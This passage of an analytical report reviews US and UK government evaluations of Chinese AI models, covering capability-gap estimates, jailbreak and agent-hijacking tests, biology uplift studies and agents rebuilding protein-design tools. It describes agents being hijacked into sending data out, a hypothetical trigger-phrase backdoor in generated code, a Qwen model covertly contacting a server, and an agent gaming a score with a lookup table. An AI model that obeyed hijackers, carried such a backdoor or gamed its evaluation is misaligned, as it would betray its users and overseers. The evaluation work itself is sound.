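The performance tests did not cover weapons either. In a December 2025 report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST (2025) listed the DeepSeek and American models' scores on eight capability benchmarks, none of which was a weapons test. The science benchmarks showed that DeepSeek's models knew about as much as the American ones. Together with the 94%, this makes it reasonable to suspect that a malicious beginner could get competent scientific help from DeepSeek's models with little resistance, but CAISI did not test this.

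The public assessment of DeepSeek's models was strongest on refusals and did not report the models' weapons knowledge. That knowledge is the more important measurement for open-weight models such as R1-0528 and gpt-oss, because refusals are the easiest barrier for a skilled user to remove. CAISI may have tested weapons knowledge and kept the results private, since publishing them could help criminals choose a model.

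Hacking is an exception, since CAISI did measure capability there. V3.1, which anyone could download, solved 40% of the Cybench puzzles. That score matters to a company worried about criminals, who cannot download GPT-5 and risk losing their accounts if they use it for crime. NIST presented the score as a shortcoming because GPT-5's was higher, which makes sense in a contest between national industries. But a potential victim of hacking would have had more reason for alarm if DeepSeek's model had matched GPT-5.

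### State narratives and downloads

According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and checked how much their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. NIST later described the score as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with.

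DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models. Ticong reports that in one dataset, V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore only about twice that of the American models in English, but the difference was much larger in Chinese. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the pattern had to come from the models and not from censorship on DeepSeek's website.

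This matters to a school or newspaper that wants to build a product on the model, and it relates to Commerce's separate concern about foreign influence, but it has no bearing on weapons.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about 11 times the earlier total. The count started from a low base because R1, which made the company famous, came out that month. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, since one engineer may download a model ten times and a company may serve a million customers from a single download.

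Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, are closer to actual use. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used as a baseline received in its first month. NIST's release says DeepSeek lagged in adoption, but it was ahead among open-weight models on OpenRouter.

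### Rivals as competitors and developers, but not as users

The adversary appears in these findings as a competitor and a developer, but never as the person using the model.

| Finding | Models compared | Role of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% more software and cyber tasks solved by the best US model | Best US model and V3.1 | Competitor |
| 35% lower average cost | GPT-5-mini and V3.1 | Competitor |
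| 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions | R1-0528 and US frontier models | Developer |
| 94% against 8% of malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | R1-0528 and US reference models | Developer |
| Four times as many misleading state narratives | DeepSeek and US reference models | Developer |
| Downloads up nearly 1,000% | DeepSeek's models over time | Competitor, and developer where the concern is how many people use flawed models |

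The two security tests, for agent hijacking and jailbreaking, are less adversary-centered than they look. DeepSeek made the models, but the attacker could be anyone. CAISI ran the same tests on American models for comparison and could have run them on a French one. For example, a thief in Ohio could hijack a DeepSeek agent in Texas without help from the Chinese government, which would gain nothing from the theft.

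None of CAISI's tests examined what a Chinese state weapons programme could do with V3.1 or, more importantly, with GPT-5. The results therefore cannot show whether American models were helping such a programme.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the assessment a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) attributed the term "adversary AI" to the report, but in NIST's release the phrase comes from Lutnick. The release also uses "adversary AI systems" when it lists CAISI's duties.

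CAISI itself concluded more cautiously that the spread of the models "may pose a risk to application developers, to consumers, and to US national security". Daily Security Review reports that CAISI's researchers described the findings as preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested. They wanted later work to cover more domains, more ways of deploying the models, and safety over a longer period.

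Lutnick's description fits the cyber results well, but not the science and mathematics results, where the models were nearly level. He was somewhat more exact in a post on X, reported by Tom's Hardware, in which he wrote that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering". But in the same post he warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI". DeepSeek controls its own app, but it has no control over a copy of V3.1 that an American company has downloaded, beyond whatever it built into the model before release.

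His claim about "foreign AI" also went well beyond the tests. CAISI examined three models from one Chinese company, which is no basis for judging models from France, South Korea or Canada.

Burnham drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. He agreed that the United States was ahead "for now", but emphasised how much DeepSeek had improved despite American restrictions on exporting advanced chips. He concluded that the restrictions were too weak and that Washington should extend and enforce them. He focused on DeepSeek's progress because a wide American lead would have been a poor argument for urgent action. Lutnick, who was promoting American products, stressed the lead instead, and neither man based his case on weapons.

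### The case against the assessment

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes models that rarely or never refuse requests, such as Dolphin, so he has a stake in how governments treat open weights, but some of his objections are good.

He complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which he said would have shown that open models generally have fewer layers of safety. CAISI did test another open model, gpt-oss, and found that, unlike DeepSeek's models, it did not help with most of the jailbroken requests. This is evidence that publishing a model's weights does not make weak safeguards unavoidable. But gpt-oss is one model from one unusually rich company. Without testing Llama, Mistral or a Chinese model from another developer, CAISI could not tell whether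 the weakness was typical of open models, of Chinese models, or only of DeepSeek.

Hartford himself called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He and CAISI could both be right if the model resists the well-known technique CAISI used but is vulnerable to others.

If OpenAI and Anthropic had monitoring systems running when CAISI tested GPT-5 and Opus 4, the 8% may partly reflect those systems, while DeepSeek's models had to rely on training alone. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what is being assessed. For misuse, the bare model is the right thing to test, because a criminal can run DeepSeek's model without a monitor. A bank that wants to use the model for customer service can add its own filters, as Hartford recommends, and should test the whole system. Organisations can also retrain the model. According to Ticong, Huawei and Zhejiang University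 made a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

Hartford objected that CAISI claimed DeepSeek's models cost more per token but gave no method. He seems to have misread the finding, which concerned the cost of reaching a similar level of performance. His complaint about the private benchmarks is stronger, because outsiders cannot rerun them or check whether the questions were fair. Testers have a good reason to keep some questions secret, since models may otherwise have seen the answers in training. But readers then have to trust the tester, and CAISI also had a duty to promote American AI.

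He also pointed out, correctly, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. A model that repeats the US government's position on a disputed event would have scored well on CAISI's questions. This doesn't invalidate the finding about Chinese narratives, but it limits the finding to one government's propaganda.

The most important objection for security is about where the model runs. Hartford distinguished between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded weights locally, which does not. He accused NIST of blurring the two by counting downloads as part of a national security risk. CAISI ran the weights itself, so its tests had little to do with the app. Local hosting does not protect against hijacking. A model on a company's own server cannot send anything out by itself, but if the company connects it to email as an agent, a hijacker can instruct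 the agent to send data out.

Hartford was right that CAISI reported no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He invited readers to run the model and check their network traffic to see that it transmits nothing. That test would catch a program that sends data to its maker, but it would miss a backdoor of the kind that the Action Plan told CAISI to look for. For example, a model could write good code until a particular phrase appears in the request and then insert a flaw, all without transmitting anything. CAISI's published findings do not establish whether DeepSeek's models contain such a backdoor.

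## How have tests of Chinese models changed since DeepSeek?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published assessments of four more Chinese models, one of them jointly with UK AISI. CAISI described more precisely how far Chinese models were behind American ones, and in one report it gave the gap in months. It still published no test of whether any of the models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It came closest when it tested how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology.

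| Model | Developer | Publication | What the tests covered | Biological or chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Capability in four subjects, censorship, downloads | Nothing reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | Capability in five subjects, cost | Nothing reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Capability in four subjects, hijacking, safeguards | Willingness to answer biology questions |
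| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Hacking | Nothing reported |

The Kimi K2 Thinking assessment was a shorter version of the 2025 DeepSeek report, without the security tests. CAISI found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on the Cybench hacking puzzles. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. It had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

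### How CAISI turns test scores into months

A simple average is a poor way to compare models over several years. Testers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common, and a score of 70% on a hard test can show more ability than 90% on an easy one. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) addressed this problem by adapting item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

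CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, in which each task has one parameter, its difficulty. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For the V4 Pro evaluation, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

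The results are easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts abilities into points, like the Elo ratings of chess players, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds. For models A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

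$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task ($10^{460/400} \approx 14$). GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

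The ratio applies to the odds of solving a single task, so the gap looks smaller in benchmark averages. If V4 Pro solved a benchmark's three tasks 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would average 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99%, 93% and 61% of the time, for an average of 85%. The odds on the averages would differ by a factor of only about 5.5. On CAISI's own set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so their odds differ by a factor of about five.

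CAISI converted the gaps in ratings into months by plotting each model's rating against its release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so CAISI estimated its capability lag as the time between their releases, about eight months. CAISI also drew a trend line for each country's leading models. The horizontal distance between the two lines, which measures China's overall lag, was also roughly eight months.

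The chart included only publicly released models, so the real American lead is longer if an American company has a stronger unreleased model, and shorter if a Chinese company does.

### Why a lag cannot show whether a model is dangerous

A lag measures how long ago an American model did as well as a Chinese one, whether or not either can do anything dangerous. With the same eight-month lag, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 could both guide a novice through making some toxin if that took 750 points, only GPT-5.5 could if it took 900, and neither could if it took 1,400.

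Nobody knows where such a threshold would fall on CAISI's scale, because the scale is based on tasks like repairing software and solving olympiad problems. The Action Plan's preview argument also depends on when an American model becomes dangerous, but the V4 Pro evaluation gives only the lag, and only for this mix of subjects.

The mixture of tests matters because the method gives each model a single ability rating, which treats a model that is behind in one subject as equally behind in the others. V4 Pro was rated 199 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but it scored slightly higher on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology (74% to 72%).

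A rival's model can also become more dangerous while falling further behind, since both countries' models are improving. In December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated network that an older model had failed to break into on every attempt. A Chinese model could be far behind those two and still break into a company with weaker protection.

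### Was V4 Pro really eight months behind?

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI defended its estimate of a longer lag by saying that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them to suit the results. It also said that it had used two tests whose questions were unlikely to have been in V4 Pro's training data: PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

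The scores are consistent with the suspicion that V4 Pro did better on familiar kinds of test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, it scored 74%, compared with 79% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. The developers may have trained their models on the sorts of problems that well-known benchmarks contain, which could explain these results without any cheating.

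CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, but it may not have chosen the right ones or given them the right weights. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the rating, and the only benchmark for it in CAISI's table is ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Weights chosen for someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics would have produced a smaller gap.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the United States and China widening, while an independent index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed it holding roughly steady. The article added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

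Part of this disagreement may come from the scales. Differences between high-scoring models look larger on CAISI's chart than on an index that averages percentages. A model that improves from 90% to 99% gains nine points on such an index but more than 400 on CAISI's scale, because its odds of success have risen elevenfold.

A gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same, so a claim that the gap is growing should specify which measure it uses. If the leading country's ratings at six-month intervals are 0, 100, 300 and 600, and its rival reaches each rating exactly six months later, the gap grows from 100 points to 200 and then 300 while the rival stays six months behind.

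GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, appeared to be closer to the American models. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies lags of about six and four months. But GLM-5.2's scores were close to V4 Pro's on most of the benchmarks that both took, and slightly lower on PortBench, at 42%. CAISI had also changed the tests, which probably explains some of the apparent catching up. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall rating included none for abstract reasoning, V4 Pro's weak point.

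CAISI also published a result that an office slanting its findings to promote American products would have had good reason to leave out. The result reversed CAISI's 2025 finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro nor much more expensive per token, so CAISI did not choose a model that DeepSeek could easily beat.

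Later estimates of the gap are mostly between three and nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that tighter American controls on chips and on copying from American models could widen the gap to nine months.

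These estimates measure different things, since some compare open models with closed ones and others compare countries. A model's score on a single index can also change when the index's makers revise their method. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but Tom's Hardware gives it 47 after such a revision.

### What GLM-5.2's biology test measured

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and other Chinese and American models a private set of sensitive biology questions, with and without publicly known jailbreaks. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request, and CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share of the questions than the other Chinese models, but it answered a much larger share than the American models, and in more detail.

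CAISI says that this test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". It therefore did not measure how much uplift GLM-5.2 provides. A long answer that used the right technical terms but got a crucial step wrong would score higher for detail than a short, correct answer, even though a novice who followed the long one would fail. As with DeepSeek's models in 2025, CAISI reported no expert grading of the answers and no uplift study.

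On both the biology and the hacking questions, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A tester who counted only refusals could record a jailbreak as successful even when it made the answer worse.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters running, as the public would use them. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloaded it would. The filters may therefore account for some of the difference, as they may have in the 2025 DeepSeek comparison.

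CAISI left the trained refusals in place in every model it tested. Because users can remove them from an open-weight model, it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The report's closest evidence of the model's underlying knowledge is its score of 91% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the strongest American models, scored 93%. Like DeepSeek's near parity in science, these similar scores are a weak guide to ability in weapons work.

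The hacking tests show how much refusals can depend on how a task is presented. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. It never refused when CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without an overtly malicious purpose. If its refusals in biology work the same way, a test made up of obviously sensitive questions could overstate how much protection they provide.

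GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on it, and none succeeded. When CAISI's software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This suggests that Chinese and open-weight models are not inevitably as vulnerable as DeepSeek's were in 2025.

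### Kimi K3 and the joint test with the British

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK and US governments' institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave companies a few days to learn about the model's hacking abilities before anyone might be able to download it. The assessment covered only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

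The first test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's own report a few weeks earlier, so small differences on this test deserve little weight. The top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

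The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 did not achieve this for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Step 17 is therefore probably less than halfway through the work.

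K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. But a real attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures, as was the case in the simulation. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalize K3 for actions that would have set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a route for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

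K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had turned off the American developers' filters to measure the most those models could do, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the institutes did. K3's scores are closer to what anyone who downloads it could expect.

It is less clear why K3 did so much worse than the American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The institutes' tests measured K3's performance, which is not evidence about how Moonshot trained it.

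The joint assessment mixes the two framings. UK AISI put its name to a chart that compares American and Chinese models over time, with a trend line for the American ones, which treats China as a competitor. The conclusion about weakly defended networks is actor-neutral, since it would apply equally to a British criminal and a Chinese intelligence officer. Journalists could choose either framing, and Shen's headline was about China being behind, while TechInformed's was about an open-weight model completing an attack.

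This overlap is easy to achieve in hacking tests. K3 carried out the simulated attack itself, so the British and American institutes could score it without recruiting novices or experts to use it. The same scores were then used to compare countries and to warn companies. A joint test of biological uplift would have required the institutes to agree on whether to measure uplift for a beginner or for a state laboratory. The K3 assessment therefore shows that the two institutes could work together on a Chinese model, but not that they agree about weapons.

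### Tests after July 2026

By November the K3 results were out of date because Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the new model scored 81 on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. Colville also reports that it was rated the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity benchmarks, and that it did not refuse any of the questions on safety grounds.

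Moonshot said it had tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing hacking-related material from its training. A similar version without those measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, which notes that nobody had independently verified the results. This kind of protection makes the model less able to hack without changing whether it refuses, so a safeguard evaluation would miss it. It is also harder to undo than a trained refusal. But if Moonshot's figures are right, the model's hacking ability still more than doubled, apparently because its general coding ability had improved.

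CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of K3.1 Pro. Private companies have tested other Chinese models, and some of their results disagree with CAISI's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial in which the Israeli company A Security had models look for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

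Each simulated application environment contained 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. The models also worked inside A Security's own system, which may have helped the weaker ones. The company did not include any of Anthropic's models. The trial is decent evidence that Chinese models can be very good at finding ordinary flaws in websites, but it provides little evidence about the harder exploits on which K3 failed.

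Outside tests matter more for Chinese models because their developers publish so little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies and found safety results for 31. Developers had made the results available by launch for only nine. Z.ai, for example, published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The companies may have run other tests privately.

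Private researchers have also looked for covert behaviour. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to do this, but none of its four newer assessments covered it. Colville reports that Cohere Labs found that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Another firm, Zenity Labs, looked for a trigger, which would have suggested a deliberate backdoor, but found no clear one. It thought an accident in training was more likely, though none of the firms that investigated could rule out a backdoor.

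## How does the UK AI Security Institute frame and test weapons risks?

UK AISI has tested some of the same Chinese models as CAISI, but it rarely calls them Chinese. It organises its work by type of harm, such as biological weapons or computer intrusion, and describes the people who might cause it mainly by their level of skill. British ministers mention hostile states more readily than the institute does, and the institute works with defence and security agencies that monitor those states.

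### A new name for much the same work

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, nearly four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

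Commerce later told CAISI to cover the same two types of weapon, and neither list includes nuclear weapons. But the British list includes crime and has no equivalent of CAISI's duty to track international competition. One reason may be that Britain has no national lead in AI to measure. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that none of the major developers is British, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

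In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". Commerce left that subject off CAISI's list that June. Neither body kept bias or freedom of speech on its agenda.

Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focused on". That was fair on weapons, since the institute had been testing models' biology and hacking skills for more than a year, sometimes jointly with the Americans. The institute added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess models' dual-use scientific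 abilities.

In July 2026 the government announced it would abolish Kyle's former department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for AI policy and for dealing with the institute.

### Threat actors ranked by skill

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute exists to give governments a scientific grasp of the dangers that advanced AI creates. The statement mentions no adversary, and "governments" includes more than Britain's.

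In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI refers to "malicious actors" and people with "harmful intentions", which identifies them only by what they want. Its tests add a level of skill. For hacking tasks it uses four levels, according to the experience a person would need to complete them:

| Level | Experience in cybersecurity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none | A data analyst or engineer |
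| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | Ransomware developers, security analysts |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veterans with deep knowledge of several fields |

Each level describes one person and specifies no nationality. A state intelligence service's hackers may be no better than a criminal gang's, but the service has more of them, more time, and secret information about its targets. The scale would therefore miss most of a state's advantages even if it named a country.

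UK AISI's chemistry and biology tests usually assume a non-expert user. Scientists with doctorates provide the standard for judging a model's answers. The results therefore show whether a novice can get expert-level advice, but are weaker evidence of whether an expert would benefit. The institute said it planned to measure how much models help "a range of users" and speed up research, which would be more relevant to a state programme.

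### Questions, protocols and failed experiments

UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques, and interpreting the output of scientific software. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

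The experts' scores are low because the institute made the questions difficult. A broad exam also probably favours a model trained on text about every technique over a scientist who has spent years on a few. Some of the experts had no doctorate, since the institute accepted professionals it considered equivalent, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. A model that beats this baseline may still give worse advice than the right specialist, but few novices with bad intentions have access to one.

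In the protocol tests, a model writes instructions for a dual-use laboratory procedure. Other models grade the instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute checked this scoring by having a selection of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. A model takes seconds to write one, while a human expert needs several hours.

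UK AISI also asks models to explain what has gone wrong in an experiment, because beginners can fail even with a good protocol. Experts scored 44% on these troubleshooting questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. The best models scored a little above 80% in biology, almost 90% higher than the experts, and every leading model the institute was testing by late 2025 beat the experts. Models took longer to catch up on questions that include photographs. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks, and no model outperformed them until mid-2025.

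Models did worse when they had to complete a whole design. In one test, they used online databases and scientific software to design plasmids, rings of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes. They could find the necessary sequences from general instructions but made errors in the complete design, such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

### What a 4.7-fold increase in odds means

UK AISI compared non-experts who wrote virus-recovery protocols with a model's help against non-experts who had only the internet. The resulting figure of 4.7 has a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, so the institute can be fairly sure that the models helped but not of how much.

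If a share $p_0$ of the internet group succeeded, the share in the group with a model would be

$$p_1 = \frac{4.7\,p_0}{1 + 3.7\,p_0}$$

The interval for $p_1$ runs from about 55% to 77% if $p_0$ was 30%, and from about 2.8% to 7.4% if $p_0$ was 1%. UK AISI published the odds ratio in the *Trends Report* without either group's success rate, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the actual result.

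Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". That is about right if success was very rare without a model. But if 30% of the internet group succeeded, the group with a model was only 2.2 times as likely to succeed. The article also said the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. But the laboratory work checked selected protocols that models had written, whereas the odds ratio of 4.7 comes from comparing what two groups of people wrote.

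In UK AISI's studies of novices doing laboratory work, participants who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have helped, or more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

### From a protocol to a weapon

None of these tests shows that anyone could complete a weapon with a model's help. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, carry out the work without being caught, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. If $p_1$ is the chance of getting a feasible protocol and $p_2$ to $p_n$ are the chances of getting through each later step, the chance of completing them all is

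$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose a model raises $p_1$ from 30% to 67%, and the chance of getting through all the later steps is one in a thousand. The overall chance of success more than doubles, from 0.03% to 0.067%, but the uplift is only 0.037 percentage points. That hardly matters for a single would-be attacker. Among 10,000 people who try, however, the expected number of successes rises from three to nearly seven. The danger from novices therefore depends heavily on how many would try, which no test of a model can measure. It also depends on whether the model helps with the later steps.

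In the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK government officials cautioned that the *Trends Report* was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". But they also said that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". To support that claim, the institute would have to compare novices with and without a model, and it published no such comparison for laboratory work.

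The scores could also be too low, because UK AISI often could not fine-tune the models and did not give them as much computing power as they could have used. An attacker who had an open-weight model and could pay for the computing power would face neither limit.

### Rebuilding and retraining biological tools

From January to September 2026, no title on AISI's *Blog* mentioned chemistry or biology, while about ten concerned hacking. On 26 October, the institute published posts about two studies of specialised biological models, which scientists use to predict or design proteins and other molecules.

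In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how biosecurity researchers at first divided the risk from AI in two. Chatbots "raise the floor" by giving novices access to dual-use knowledge, and biological models "raise the ceiling" for experts. The paper warns that coding agents, which write and run software on their own, could help people modify biological models or build harmful ones.

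*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild existing biological tools. Some developers keep a tool's code private or admit only vetted users, partly to prevent misuse. This protection fails if anyone can ask an agent to copy the tool from its published description. The researchers, from UK AISI and SecureBio, gave four agents the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool. Each attempt had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet access.

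All four agents roughly matched the published performance of the simplest tool, a private program for designing molecules. On ProteinMPNN, which proposes a chemical sequence for a protein of a given shape, Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 112.5% of the original tool's result, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 97.7%. The researchers attribute scores above 100% to agents optimising for the one scoring measure, which was specified in advance, and do not claim that the copies were better tools. An average attempt at ProteinMPNN cost about $19.

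No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it had made a lookup table of known structures instead of training a model. The tool's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same time limit, so the agents may have failed because they lacked time and computing power.

Agents did only a little better on ProteinMPNN with the full paper than with the abstract, averaging 92% instead of 85%, so a developer would have gained little protection by withholding details of the method. But some agents may have remembered the tool from their training, since its code is public, and an automated check found possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts. Real imitators would also have to find the training data themselves. The study is good evidence that hiding a tool's code is a weak safeguard,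 but the tasks were ordinary scientific ones, and success at them does not show that an agent could build a tool for making weapons.

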